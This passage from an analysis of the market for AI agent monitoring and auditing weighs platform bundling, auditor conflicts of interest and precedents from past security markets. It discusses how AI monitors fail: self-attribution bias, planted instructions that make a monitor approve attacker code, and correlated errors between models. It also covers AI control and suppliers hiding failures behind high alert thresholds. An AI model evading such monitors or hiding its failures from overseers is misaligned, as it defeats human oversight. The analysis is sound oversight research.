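
Nalebuff (2004), in *Bundling as an Entry Barrier*, reached a similar result for a company with market power in two products. By selling them together, the company can defend both without setting a low price for each. Nalebuff found that the gain from keeping rivals out was much larger than the gain from charging different customers different prices, the traditional explanation for bundling. Both papers' results depend on the assumptions of a model, so they don't prove that bundling will have this effect in this market, but they are a reason to look for it in earlier security markets.

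Microsoft's prices are close to those in the example. Agent 365, its monitoring and containment product, costs $15 per user per month on its own. It also comes in a $99 bundle called E7, with office and security software (E5), an AI assistant and extra access controls, according to the company blog post *Microsoft 365 E7 and Agent 365 are now generally available* (carolinestanford, 2026). SAMexpert, a software licensing site, puts the separate prices of those three other components at $60, $30 and $12, or $102 in total. A customer that wants all three therefore pays $3 less per user by buying the bundle, so a specialist has to compete with a monitoring product that lowers that customer's bill.

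Most of this pressure disappears for a customer that does not want the whole bundle. Licensing School's *Agent 365 FAQs* (2026) confirm that the cheaper E3 and E5 licences do not include Agent 365. A company with 1,000 employees on E5 would pay $180,000 a year to add it for everyone. In the earlier example, if the platform charged $15 for its monitor, the specialist could charge up to $35. Microsoft's separate price for the monitor also suggests that it expects some customers to pay for oversight.

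A specialist can also offer to watch agents that the platform vendor did not supply. Microsoft (2026) describes a company whose sales team builds agents with Salesforce, whose data team uses Databricks and whose developers use Amazon. If each supplier monitors only its own agents, the security staff have to work in three consoles and may miss an attack that passes from one system to another. The company would have good reason to pay for a monitor that covers all the agents.

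The need to cover several suppliers favours one common monitor, but a large platform vendor such as Microsoft could sell that too. Microsoft's Agent 365 can list agents from all three of those suppliers in one place, and Microsoft is extending its identity controls to agents from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Organisations have registered more than 50 million agents in the product since its launch in May 2026, though they do not necessarily monitor all of them closely or pay extra to do so. Some of these features are still in preview, and their capabilities vary by platform, which leaves specialists an opening for now. A specialist may also suit a company that wants to be free to leave Microsoft.

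### Agents that come with their own oversight

Besides selling a monitor with its platform, a vendor can build limits into the software that runs the agent, where it sees each payment request before the payment goes out. A specialist company needs a connection at the same point, and the platform vendor may change that connection whenever it updates its product.

Agents may also make fewer mistakes. In the Gordon–Loeb example, lowering the initial probability of an incident from 20% to 5% reduced the company's optimal spending to zero. A model that improved this much would remove the need for a separate monitor, and the company would get it by updating its agent.

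But a company that trusts its agent more will probably give it more responsibility. The invoice agent might start to negotiate contracts, raising the possible loss from $2 million to $8 million. If the probability of an incident falls to 5% at the same time, the best spend is $100,000 again, because in this model it depends on the probability multiplied by the loss. Catalini and colleagues expect agents to move towards longer tasks with higher stakes. Nobody knows whether the stakes will rise as fast as the error rate falls. If they do, companies will still need oversight, though the agent's supplier could provide it.

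**The supplier's conflict of interest** is a better argument for a separate seller. A supplier that monitors its own agents may lose sales if the monitor reports many failures. It can set the alert threshold so high that few alerts appear, and the customer may never know. An independent vendor may be tempted to report too many failures, since it sells more when agents look dangerous, but it gains nothing by hiding them.

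Companies that train AI models have often been slow to accept outside checks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored their written safety policies. Only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored above 25% for having a board committee explicitly responsible for AI safety. Anthropic and G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, made firm commitments to outside reviews of their compliance, but many other commitments to external audit were discretionary. The scores suggest that customers should not count on suppliers to volunteer for independent scrutiny, although they concern the governance of powerful models and do not show that a supplier would hide an ordinary error from a paying customer.

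The conflict matters most for audits, where the customer is paying for a believable opinion, and less for a spending limit, which the customer can test by trying to exceed it.

**Self-checking** also has a technical weakness. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models and found that they judged an action more leniently when the conversation made it look like their own. In one test, GPT-5 wrote fixes for software bugs and then rated whether they were correct. When it rated them in a fresh conversation, it scored 0.99 at separating correct fixes from incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When it rated each fix in the same response that produced it, the score dropped to 0.89. In another setting, the bias made a monitor five times as likely to approve code that followed an attacker's planted instruction.

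Showing the action to the model in a new conversation, as something the user has supplied, greatly reduces the problem. This remedy is inexpensive and does not require a different model, let alone a different company. Khullar and colleagues make a strong case for separate checking, but a supplier can do that checking with its own software.

**Shared errors** between an agent and a monitor built on a similar model seem to give an independent seller a stronger argument. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar errors when they come from the same developer or share a base architecture, so a specialist could offer a monitor from another model family. But accurate models also tend to share errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable.

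The benefit of using models from different families may be small, however. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open-weight models from five families judge whether the same claims were true or false. They read each model's verdicts from its internal activity as well as from its answers. With one method of reading that activity, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% within a family. With another method, it was slightly higher across families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

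The reason is that two checkers can fail together by coincidence. If they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of all problems, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term covers the errors that two unrelated checkers would both miss, and the second covers the effect of similarity between checkers. Gorbett and colleagues found that correlation accounts for about half of the shared errors, so a modest reduction in correlation does little to reduce them.

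The same formula shows how much a specialist could charge a company that keeps the platform's monitor and adds the specialist's. The platform misses 40% of the $100 loss and the specialist misses 20%. The price of $20 assumed that the specialist catches everything the platform does. If they catch different things, the company gains more from having both:

| Correlation between the monitors' misses | Expected loss with both | Most the specialist can charge |
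|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | $8 | $32 |
| 0.26 | $13 | $27 |
| 0.36 | $15 | $25 |
| 0.61 (the highest possible here) | $20 | $20 |

Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 raises the highest price the specialist could charge by about $2. If the specialist kept the correlation at 0.36 but caught 90% of problems, it could charge about $31. The correlations come from models judging simple claims, so these prices are only an illustration, but accuracy looks like a better selling point than a different model family. A platform vendor can also get the same variety by renting a checker from another developer.

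### Spending that follows accidents

Companies also decide how much to spend by looking at what has gone wrong recently, which suggests that spending tends to return to an equilibrium when something disturbs it. An AI company has commercial reasons to do a certain amount of safety work. If an outsider does some of that work, the company may cut back, in which case the total rises by less than the outsider contributed.

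Suppose, for example, that a charity publishes a free tool that halves the invoice company's initial risk, from 20% to 10%. If the company kept spending $100,000, its risk would end up at 5%. But its best spend is now only $41,000, which leaves the risk at 7%, still lower than the 10% it would have had without the tool. The vendors lose more than half of their revenue from this customer.

Outside work is less likely to replace companies' own work if they would never have done it for commercial reasons, as with very ambitious research or campaigns for new laws. An ordinary monitor is more likely to do so, because a company might build or buy one anyway.

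The other part of the argument is that demand for safety depends on awareness of risk. A visible accident alarms companies, governments and the public, and they demand more safety. The extra safety prevents accidents, the alarm fades and budgets shrink until something else goes wrong. A monitor that works well may therefore prevent the accidents that persuade people to buy monitors. If two years without an accident led the invoice company to believe that its initial risk was 5% when it was 20%, it would cancel its protection altogether. Vendors would then struggle to find customers with a recurring budget.

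This picture is simplified, and more capable agents could change it. If the damage agents can do grows each year, spending that rises after an accident may not fall all the way back to its earlier level. That would help oversight in general without favouring any particular seller.

A product can also keep customers aware of the risk without an accident. When a containment product blocks a $94,000 payment to a fraudster, it can show the customer the loss it prevented, which gives the customer a reason to renew even after a year without losses. A platform vendor can show the same list of blocked payments, so the list helps independent sellers only where their products catch things the platform has missed.

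Outside pressure can sustain spending through years with few incidents, because a company that must satisfy a regulator has to pay even if it is not worried. But the company may not buy the safest product. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* points out that a developer under pressure from regulators, its own staff or the public will choose measures that satisfy those people. Even outside risk assessors have to concentrate on dangers they can explain to their audience, so the developer will work on those dangers too.

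Such pressure is the best of these answers for an independent seller, because a regulator or customer can insist that someone other than the supplier does the checking. The seller then needs a product whose results outsiders can understand. Redwood Research favours AI control, which means limiting the harm a model could do even if it were trying to cause harm, partly because outsiders can evaluate control more reliably than a model's aims. On that reasoning, a containment product that has survived a public attempt to break it would be easier to sell to a regulator than a promise that the agent's aims are good.

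## Experiments and field studies on paid auditors

A law or a large customer can require a company to buy an audit, but that requirement alone doesn't ensure the audit is accurate. When the audited company picks and pays the auditor, as under the Common Criteria, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Researchers have measured the effects of this conflict of interest in factory inspections, website seals and credit ratings, and have tested remedies in a laboratory. Audits of AI agents involve the same conflict, but some of the remedies are harder to apply to them.

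### Factories that could not choose their auditor

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered heavily polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired an auditor, who was supposed to visit three times and measure pollutants in its air and waste water. An auditor who filed false reports could lose its licence, and no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

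Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. They took all 473 plants in two regions that came under one part of the scheme, put 233 of them under new rules for two years, and left the other 240 under the old ones. Chance decided which plants went into which group. The new rules had four parts:

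- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor's.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on accuracy.

To measure accuracy, the researchers calculated for each pollutant

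(auditor's reading − repeat reading) / standard deviation of the repeat readings

and averaged the results. A score of zero meant that the auditor and the college agreed. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% of plants exceeded it. Auditors reported 73% of their readings just under the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. These firms reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them under the new rules, so the improvement came from the contract rather than from recruiting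 more honest auditors.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, although a few extremely dirty plants in that group account for part of the gap. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. Accurate reports changed plants' behaviour where the regulator was prepared to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was just above the limit.

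Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four parts. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the money had its own effect. But the researchers think the parts depend on each other. An auditor could take a higher fee and still report falsely if nobody repeated the readings, and repeat readings would help less if plants could still hire auditors known for leniency. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief from one of the study's funders, the regulator approved the changes in advance and took part in the study team. Researchers without its authority could hardly have stopped plants from choosing their own auditors.

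Gujarat's old system is a warning to sellers of agent audits that requiring companies to buy audits may not make the reports trusted. Plants had to buy an audit every year from an independent firm, so the market had recurring budgets and many sellers. But the regulator distrusted the reports and reviewed them mostly as a formality. The invoice company would pick and pay its own auditor, as the Gujarat plants did.

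Two people can measure pollution against a limit with the same equipment, but an auditor of the invoice agent also has to decide which attacks to try and how many failures are too many, and the standards for these decisions are new. If the company installs a new model between the audit and the re-check, the re-checker can't conclude anything about the auditor from a different result. Brundage and colleagues warn that such changes can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. The company could keep a frozen copy of the agent so that the re-checker can test exactly what the auditor tested, probably for less than the cost of a second factory visit. This would expose a careless auditor, but it would not show whether the current version is safe.

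Re-checking is also harder when failures are rare. If an agent obeys one planted instruction in 1,000, a re-checker who tries 100 such instructions has a 90% chance of seeing no failure, and needs to try about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. In Gujarat, by contrast, a single reading could reveal that an industrial plant was over the limit.

### Liability, reputation and competition

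A laboratory experiment can test remedies separately when a field experiment has to combine them. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, had 936 students play sellers and buyers over 16 rounds. Each buyer was equally likely to need a basic or a thorough service, and only the seller knew which. The basic service cost the seller 2 points and the thorough one 6. The service was worth 10 points to the buyer if it met the need and nothing if it fell short. Either side could earn 1.6 points by not trading.

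A dishonest seller could provide too little, provide more than necessary, or charge for the thorough service after providing the basic one. The experiment switched four safeguards on and off, in all 16 combinations:

- With *liability*, the seller had to provide a service that met the buyer's need.
- With *verifiability*, the seller could charge only for the service actually provided.
- With *reputation*, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before.
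- With *competition*, buyers could compare the prices of four sellers and choose among them.

| Safeguard | Buyers who traded | Buyers needing the thorough service who got the basic one | Share of the possible gains from trade achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| Liability only | 82% | Impossible | 84% |
| Verifiability only | 50% | 60% | 16% |
| Reputation only | 63% | 56% | 27% |
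| Competition only | 73% | 73% | 13% |

Liability was the only safeguard that made a large difference by itself. Verifiability had almost no effect, although standard theory had predicted that it would work as well as liability. Reputation reduced overcharging from 88% to 62% of the cases where it was possible and persuaded more people to buy, but sellers were no more likely to provide enough. Competition cut the average price from about 7.1 points to 5.4 but did not make sellers more honest. Verifiability, reputation and competition had more effect in combination, when the share of buyers who got too little fell to 36% and the market achieved 46% of the possible gains.

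Without any safeguard, buyers earned an average of 1.0 point per round, less than the 1.6 they could have had by staying out of the market. Liability raised their earnings to 2.1 points, and liability with competition raised them to 4.6. But with both in place, sellers earned only 1.2 points, so they too would have done better to stay out. Audit firms facing strict liability and strong price competition might also find the business unattractive.

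The experiment resembles the situation of a company that buys an audit for its own protection. Verifiability corresponds to a log proving that the auditor ran 3,000 attacks on the agent. The customer can see that the attacks were run but not whether they were the ones that mattered, and a new standard does little to help the customer judge that. Reputation would probably do even less for agent audits than it did in the laboratory. The students learned at the end of each round whether the service had been sufficient, and those who had received too little traded in the next round only 32% of the time, compared with 57% for those who had received enough. The invoice company might not learn for years that its auditor had missed something.

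Liability is also harder to arrange outside a laboratory. In the laboratory, the software removed the option of providing too little service. Dulleck and colleagues point out that a court may be unable to establish whether a service was adequate, and that the result may depend on what the customer did. For example, if the invoice company gives its agent a new payment tool after the audit and then loses money, the auditor will blame the tool.

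The most important difference is that the students playing buyers wanted the right service, while a company that needs only a certificate may prefer a lenient auditor. Competition among auditors could then reward leniency.

### Which websites bought a seal

Websites could pay a certifier such as TRUSTe up to $7,999 a year for a seal to show visitors worried about privacy. Certification was voluntary and fairly easy to get. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) examined whether certified sites deserved more trust than others.

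Edelman measured trustworthiness using ratings from SiteAdvisor, where he served on the advisory board. SiteAdvisor's software gave a different email address to every web form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also used separate virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan for spyware. Edelman compared these ratings with the certifiers' membership lists for about half a million popular sites.

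| | Sites | Rated untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Certified by TRUSTe | 924 | 5.4% |
| Not certified by TRUSTe | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| Certified by BBBOnLine's privacy programme | 287 | 1.0% |
| Not certified by BBBOnLine's privacy programme | 529,094 | 2.5% |

A certificate is a reason to trust a site only if good sites are more likely to hold it than bad ones. Edelman found that about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who saw the seal had reason to trust the site less. The result held when he allowed for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail the tests.

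This does not mean that certification made sites worse, since sites with something to hide may have been keener to buy a certificate. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of themselves. It had revoked two certificates in ten years, and had decided that none of 3,416 complaints since January 2003 required a member to change anything. TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy, and that two of the four bad members Edelman had named were no longer in the programme, while a third had never been certified. It also acknowledged that an accreditation programme like its own "will err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy".

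The quality of TRUSTe's members seems to have declined gradually. None of its 61 members in July 1998 had a bad rating when Edelman checked them years later, but 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006 did. The 2006 list includes sites that the main comparison left out. Early, reputable members may have earned the seal a trust that later members exploited. Buyers therefore can't assume that later holders of a new certificate for AI agents will be as good as the first.

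BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely, and its members did better, although the difference was not statistically significant. It had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applications. The programme later closed to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined. The more lenient certifier survived, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to sell rigorous audits to customers who are not required to have them.

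Certificates for agents share the main weakness of the seals, because the certified company pays and, under AIUC-1, decides which agent to submit. AIUC-1 does require hostile testing, which is much more demanding than a self-assessment. But a lenient agent certificate would be harder to expose than a lenient seal. SiteAdvisor could test half a million public websites from outside, and spam arrives within days, whereas the invoice agent works inside a company, and outsiders may never hear about a bad payment.

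### Shopping for a lenient judge

Credit ratings also resemble agent audits in that defaults can be rare, so a lenient rating may go unnoticed for years. The company that issues a bond usually pays for its rating. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings widened when the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's surveillance team judged securities built from pooled debts more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team did, and that the difference between the teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

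These studies compare existing ratings and are not experiments, so other differences between the agencies or teams may explain part of the gap. Rating agencies can also learn from long records of defaults, while auditors of AI agents have very little history to use. The research does suggest that having investors pay is a workable alternative, since they were willing to pay an agency for information for their own use.

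Reformers have found it hard to change who pays auditors. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a body to oversee the auditors of public companies. Three former heads of the securities regulator also supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt such a rule. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to require payment upfront, which makes it harder for a client to withhold the fee until it sees a rating it likes. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

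A dispute over security compliance reports is closer to the market for agent audits. A SOC 2 report gives an outside auditor's opinion on how a company protects its customers' data, and many business customers ask for one. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused the startup Delve of inventing evidence for its customers and drafting the conclusions that willing audit firms then signed (deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*). Sacra's *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI* puts the number of nearly identical reports at 493. The alleged evidence included notes of board meetings that never took place, according to *Fraudulent GRC Allegations* by Shnider (2026), who works for Coalfire, a competing assessor.

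Delve denies the allegations. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the company says that independent auditors, not Delve, issue the final opinions, and that what its accuser called pre-filled evidence was standard templates. An anonymous accusation and a competitor's summary of it are weak evidence of what Delve did. Kelly (2026), in *Boardroom*, a column in the internal auditors' magazine, warns company boards more broadly about a growing number of cheap providers whose SOC reports may be unreliable.

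Several of Delve's customers, including the software companies Lovable and Wispr Flow, announced that they were moving to competing platforms, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Sacra expects established suppliers to gain business as Delve's customers redo their certifications. The scandal shifted spending to other sellers but didn't end it, presumably because these customers still needed a report to show their own clients.

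SOC 2 has been widely used for years, so if the allegations are true, a mature standard did not prevent empty reports. Agent audits would face the same pressure for speed and low prices, with less agreement about what a proper examination involves. A copied report would also be harder to spot if every agent had different tools and permissions, because few readers would know what the report should contain.

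### Terms for an audit of an agent

**Choice of auditor.** The evidence favours letting someone other than the audited company choose the auditor. For the invoice agent, this could be an insurer, a regulator or the large customer that asked for the certificate. Random assignment from a list of qualified firms worked in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues suggest appointing an auditor for more than a year where it needs time to learn a client's affairs, and it would probably need time to learn an agent's tools and permissions too. Whoever picks the auditor should also decide which agent and which tools the audit covers. Otherwise the company could submit only its safest agent.

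The auditor should receive a fixed fee that covers the work and does not depend on the result. The money can still come from the audited companies, for example through an industry levy. Brundage and colleagues also consider payment by insurers, regulators and business customers, but recommend none yet because there is so little evidence. The Gujarat pool used money raised for the study, so the experiment does not show that plants would have paid into it willingly. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, but the benefits were cleaner air and water, which went mostly to other people.

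A separate body should repeat a random sample of audits. In Gujarat, the colleges that did the re-checks held a different class of licence and could never compete to audit the same plants. If an agent audit and a full repeat each cost $50,000, repeating one in five audits adds $10,000 to the average bill. The re-checker would need a frozen copy of the agent and tests that neither the company nor the original auditor had seen. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want an audit's findings to lapse automatically when the facts behind them change, which for an agent might mean a new model or a new payment tool.

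The laboratory results support making auditors financially liable for poor work. A workable rule might hold them liable for faults that a competent auditor would have found in the version examined, and make the company responsible for later changes. Edelman suggests a similar negligence standard for website certifiers. TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its seal at all. In the Delve case, IANS Research warns that legal exposure may fall on the companies that relied on the reports.

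A small audit firm could not pay for a large loss, so it would need insurance, but insurance helps only if the insurer examines the auditor's work. Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, models a professional firm that promises to pay damages if it fails to catch an AI system's errors. The promise is informative when it costs a careless firm more than a careful one. In the model, the range of jobs over which clients can use it to tell the two apart is proportional to

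W + (1 + λ)qK

where W is the firm's own capital, K is the amount the insurer can pay, λ is the insurer's markup, and q is the probability that the insurer's examination reveals how careful the firm is. With $1 million of capital, $10 million of insurance and a markup of 20%, the total is $7 million if the insurer finds out half the time. If it never looks, the total is $1 million, the same as with no insurance at all.

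## What earlier security markets show

For about 40 years, companies have had to choose between specialist security products and the security features that larger suppliers include in their own products. Some specialists grew into large companies. Others sold to bigger firms within a few years, and customers kept paying for the specialists' inventions. The managers who make these choices will probably also decide how to monitor and contain agents.

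### How companies buy security

A large company usually has a chief information security officer, or security chief, who divides one budget among staff, software and outside services. Security budgets grew by 4% in 2025, a five-year low, according to ASIS International's *More Money for More Problems*. IT spending grew faster, according to IANS's *2025 Security Budget Benchmark Summary Report*, which draws on 587 security chiefs. Security's share of IT budgets fell from 11.9% to 10.9%, still slightly above the 5 to 10% in Hobbhahn's analogy.

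At 4% growth, a $5 million security budget gains $200,000 a year. Microsoft's Agent 365 for 1,000 employees would take $180,000 of that, leaving $20,000 for pay rises and other suppliers' price increases. Some industries have increased their security spending by more. RH-ISAC's *CISO Benchmark Report Finds AI Driving New Era of Cybersecurity Risk* (2026), a survey of more than 200 security chiefs in retail and hospitality, reports that security budgets rose from 0.57% to 0.75% of revenue and that AI was the leading concern.

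*Announcing the 2026 Cyber 150* (Stiennon, 2026) counts more than 4,000 security vendors and 378 companies in AI security. But the top 12 vendors received 48.6% of spending on security technology in early 2023, according to the research firm Canalys, and 53.2% by the second quarter of 2024, according to Security MEA.

No company dominates security as a whole. Gartner estimates that security spending will total $247.5 billion in 2026, according to Software Strategies Blog's *Security vendors are outgrowing Gartner’s 12.7% forecast*. Palo Alto Networks, the largest of the 17 listed vendors in the blog's comparison, would earn about 5.5% of that at its latest quarterly rate. The comparison leaves out Microsoft, which Futurum (2025) expected to earn over $21 billion from security in 2024, or about 11% of Gartner's total for that year. Growth is more concentrated. Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet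 and CrowdStrike accounted for 61% of the revenue that the 17 vendors added over the past year, although part of Palo Alto's gain came from buying CyberArk.

Stiennon, whose firm sells data on security vendors, doesn't think platforms will win. He argues in Breen's *‘Platformisation is a myth.’ According to Long Standing Cyber Analyst* that with 4,000 vendors in the market, no platform can ever do everything. That may be true, but a specialist can lose customers once a platform does the specialist's one job well enough.

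Research firms influence these purchases by naming the categories in which buyers compare products. Forrester's *Security Planning 2026* recommends which technologies security chiefs should invest in, drop or try out. The choice of category can also change which vendor appears to lead. Omdia's estimate in ICT Business' *Top Strategic Trends in Software Engineering for 2025 and Beyond* puts Palo Alto Networks first in network security in 2024, with a 28.4% share. Dell'Oro Group (2026) measures a category called "hybrid mesh firewall", which Cisco led in 2025 with a 25% share.

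Research firms have not agreed on a category for products that secure agents. Gartner calls its category "guardian agents". SACR's *Emerging Agentic Identity Access Platforms (AIAP)* proposes a product that finds agents, authorises them, gives them access and stops them when necessary. KuppingerCole (2026), a European research firm, introduced two more categories in April. A security chief can choose laptop protection from a ranked list, but to contain an invoice agent, they must first work out which list to use. Spending is still small. Gartner (2026) expects spending on securing AI to reach almost $4.8 billion in 2027, less than 2% of its forecast for all security spending.

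### Five older markets

Five older markets meet the four conditions for a stable category to different degrees.

| Market | Recurring budget | Bought separately | Independent sellers survived | Agreed measure of quality | What mainly decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer antivirus | Yes | Less than before | A few, after mergers | Yes | Microsoft controlled Windows and caught up on quality |
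| Endpoint detection | Yes | Often | Yes | Partly | A technical lead, and data from many customers |
| Cloud access brokers | Yes | Rarely | Very few | Partly | Network suites already handled the traffic |
| Payment fraud detection | Yes | Yes | Yes, alongside larger groups | Yes | Losses that banks could count, and shared data |
| Audit of company accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes, but four firms dominate | Partly | A legal duty to buy from an independent firm |

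Microsoft first tried to sell antivirus software separately, launching Windows Live OneCare in 2006 at $49.95 a year. It replaced OneCare in 2009 with a free product, Security Essentials, and built antivirus protection into Windows 8 in 2012.

Microsoft's free software was poor at first. In late 2012 Security Essentials lost its certification from AV-TEST, a German testing laboratory, which gave customers a good reason to keep paying the specialists. By 2019 AV-TEST was giving Microsoft's built-in software full marks. The public tests that had once helped the specialists now showed customers that the free product was good enough.

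The antivirus specialists merged and began selling other products. Avast bought its rival AVG in 2016, and NortonLifeLock merged with Avast in 2022 to form Gen Digital. Gen Digital now earns at least $3 billion a year, and its revenue grew by 12% in its latest quarter, according to Software Strategies Blog. But it also sells identity protection and other services, so its growth does not show that people still want to pay for antivirus alone.

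**Endpoint detection** records what programs do on each laptop or server and looks for suspicious sequences of actions. Unlike traditional antivirus software, which compares files with known malicious ones, it can catch an attack that uses no such file. A Gartner analyst named the category in 2013, the year CrowdStrike launched its product. Microsoft announced its own version in 2016.

By then CrowdStrike had a technical lead and a growing store of data. It collected records from all its customers in its own cloud, so an attack on one could improve detection for the others. It also protected computers that did not run Windows.

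Microsoft still became the largest seller. It says the research firm IDC ranked it first in endpoint security in 2024. But CrowdStrike stayed in the market. The two together hold about 40% of it, according to IT Channel Oxygen's *Gartner names 6 ‘leaders’ in $18bn endpoint protection market. Who are they?* (2026), and Gartner has named the same six leaders every year since 2023. Software Strategies Blog compares Gartner's forecast of 14.5% growth for endpoint protection in 2026 with growth of 26% at CrowdStrike and 21% at SentinelOne, another specialist.

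CrowdStrike's customers also proved hard for rivals to win away. In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of Windows machines. Even so, the company's revenue in the quarter to April 2025 was about a fifth higher than a year earlier, as IT Channel Oxygen's *Growth of cybersecurity ‘Titans’ accelerates in Q1 amid platform adoption* (2025) reports.

The older specialists did much worse. Symantec sold its business-security division to Broadcom in 2019, and McAfee's became part of Trellix. Gartner now classes both Broadcom and Trellix as niche players. An early lead in agent monitoring may therefore be worth little if someone finds a better method.

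Endpoint detection is the most encouraging precedent for agent monitors, since both record what software does and look for suspicious patterns. But vendors of agent monitors may gain less of an advantage from customer data, because a company may refuse to let a vendor learn from records that contain contracts, salaries or customer details. Buyers also lack an agreed score for endpoint products. MITRE, a US non-profit, has published tests since 2018 but does not rank the products, so each vendor can claim to have won.

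CrowdStrike has since become a platform vendor itself, and in November 2026 it agreed to buy the network security company Zscaler for $43.9 billion (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On CrowdStrike's 'Watershed' Zscaler Acquisition Deal*). S&P Global (2025) had already described security platforms forming around six areas and then combining across them. A successful agent specialist might also become a platform vendor, and its customers could then end up buying agent monitoring as part of a suite after all.

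**Cloud access brokers.** When employees began storing company files in services such as Dropbox, security staff often could not see which services employees used or what they uploaded. Gartner named a new category, the cloud access security broker, in 2012. A broker sits between employees and cloud services, or connects directly to those services, and can report or block risky activity.

Larger companies bought most of the leading brokers within about five years. Microsoft bought Adallom in 2015, Cisco bought CloudLock in 2016, and McAfee agreed to buy Skyhigh Networks in 2017. Many of the buyers already sold products that inspected employees' web traffic, so they could add a broker's rules to those products and spare customers a second inspection system. In 2019 Gartner named the combined network and security suite "secure access service edge".

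Customers kept paying for the function, and Gartner (2025) still listed cloud access brokers among the main drivers of growth in security software. But according to Software Strategies Blog's *Top 10 security categories where VC funding trails Gartner’s 2026 growth forecast*, established vendors hold all of the separate broker category, which Gartner projects at $7.1 billion, and no start-up in it has raised money since January 2025. A forecast of strong spending on agent containment would therefore be weak evidence that new companies could earn any of it.

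Netskope, one of the early brokers, stayed independent by building a full network security suite, and went public in 2025. Its revenue grew 29% in its latest quarter, slightly less than the 31.4% growth Gartner expects for the suite category this year.

A gateway that checks an agent's tool calls looks a lot like a cloud access broker, and cloud suppliers that already run such gateways have the same advantage over specialists.

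**Payment fraud detection.** A fraud detection system scores each card payment before the bank approves it. Falcon, one of the oldest, has used neural networks since 1992 and now protects about four billion cards, according to the German trade magazine cards Karten cartes (2026). *How Fraud Defences Must Evolve to Protect Agentic Commerce*, published by Falcon's seller, FICO, describes using written rules and machine learning together to check thousands of transactions a second.

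Banks can work out what a fraud-detection product is worth. Suppose a bank handles a million card payments of $80 each, and 1,000 are fraudulent. A product that stops 70% of the frauds saves $56,000. If it also declines 5,000 honest payments, at a cost to the bank of $2 each, the bank is $46,000 better off before paying for the product. The bank can run the same calculation on a rival product next month.

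The law also gives banks and merchants a reason to buy fraud prevention products. US cardholders owe at most $50 for unauthorised use of a credit card, so most of the loss falls on banks and merchants, which can act to reduce it. Vendors improve their products with data from many banks, because a criminal who has attacked one bank will often try the same method on another.

More than 30 years after Falcon appeared, KuppingerCole's *Fraud Reduction Intelligence Platforms* (2025) still treats fraud detection as a separate category. It profiles specialists such as Futurae and HUMAN Security alongside IBM. But larger groups have bought some specialists, including Featurespace, which Visa acquired in 2024.

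Britain made annual audits of company accounts compulsory in 1900, and the US securities laws of 1933 and 1934 required independent audits for listed companies. Many large American companies already paid for audits because investors and the New York Stock Exchange wanted them, but the law kept companies from dropping the audit in a bad year.

Since 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has also barred the auditor of a US public company from keeping that client's books or designing its financial information systems, so a supplier of those services cannot bundle the audit with them. A law that required audits of AI agents but let each agent's supplier perform them would help independent audit firms much less.

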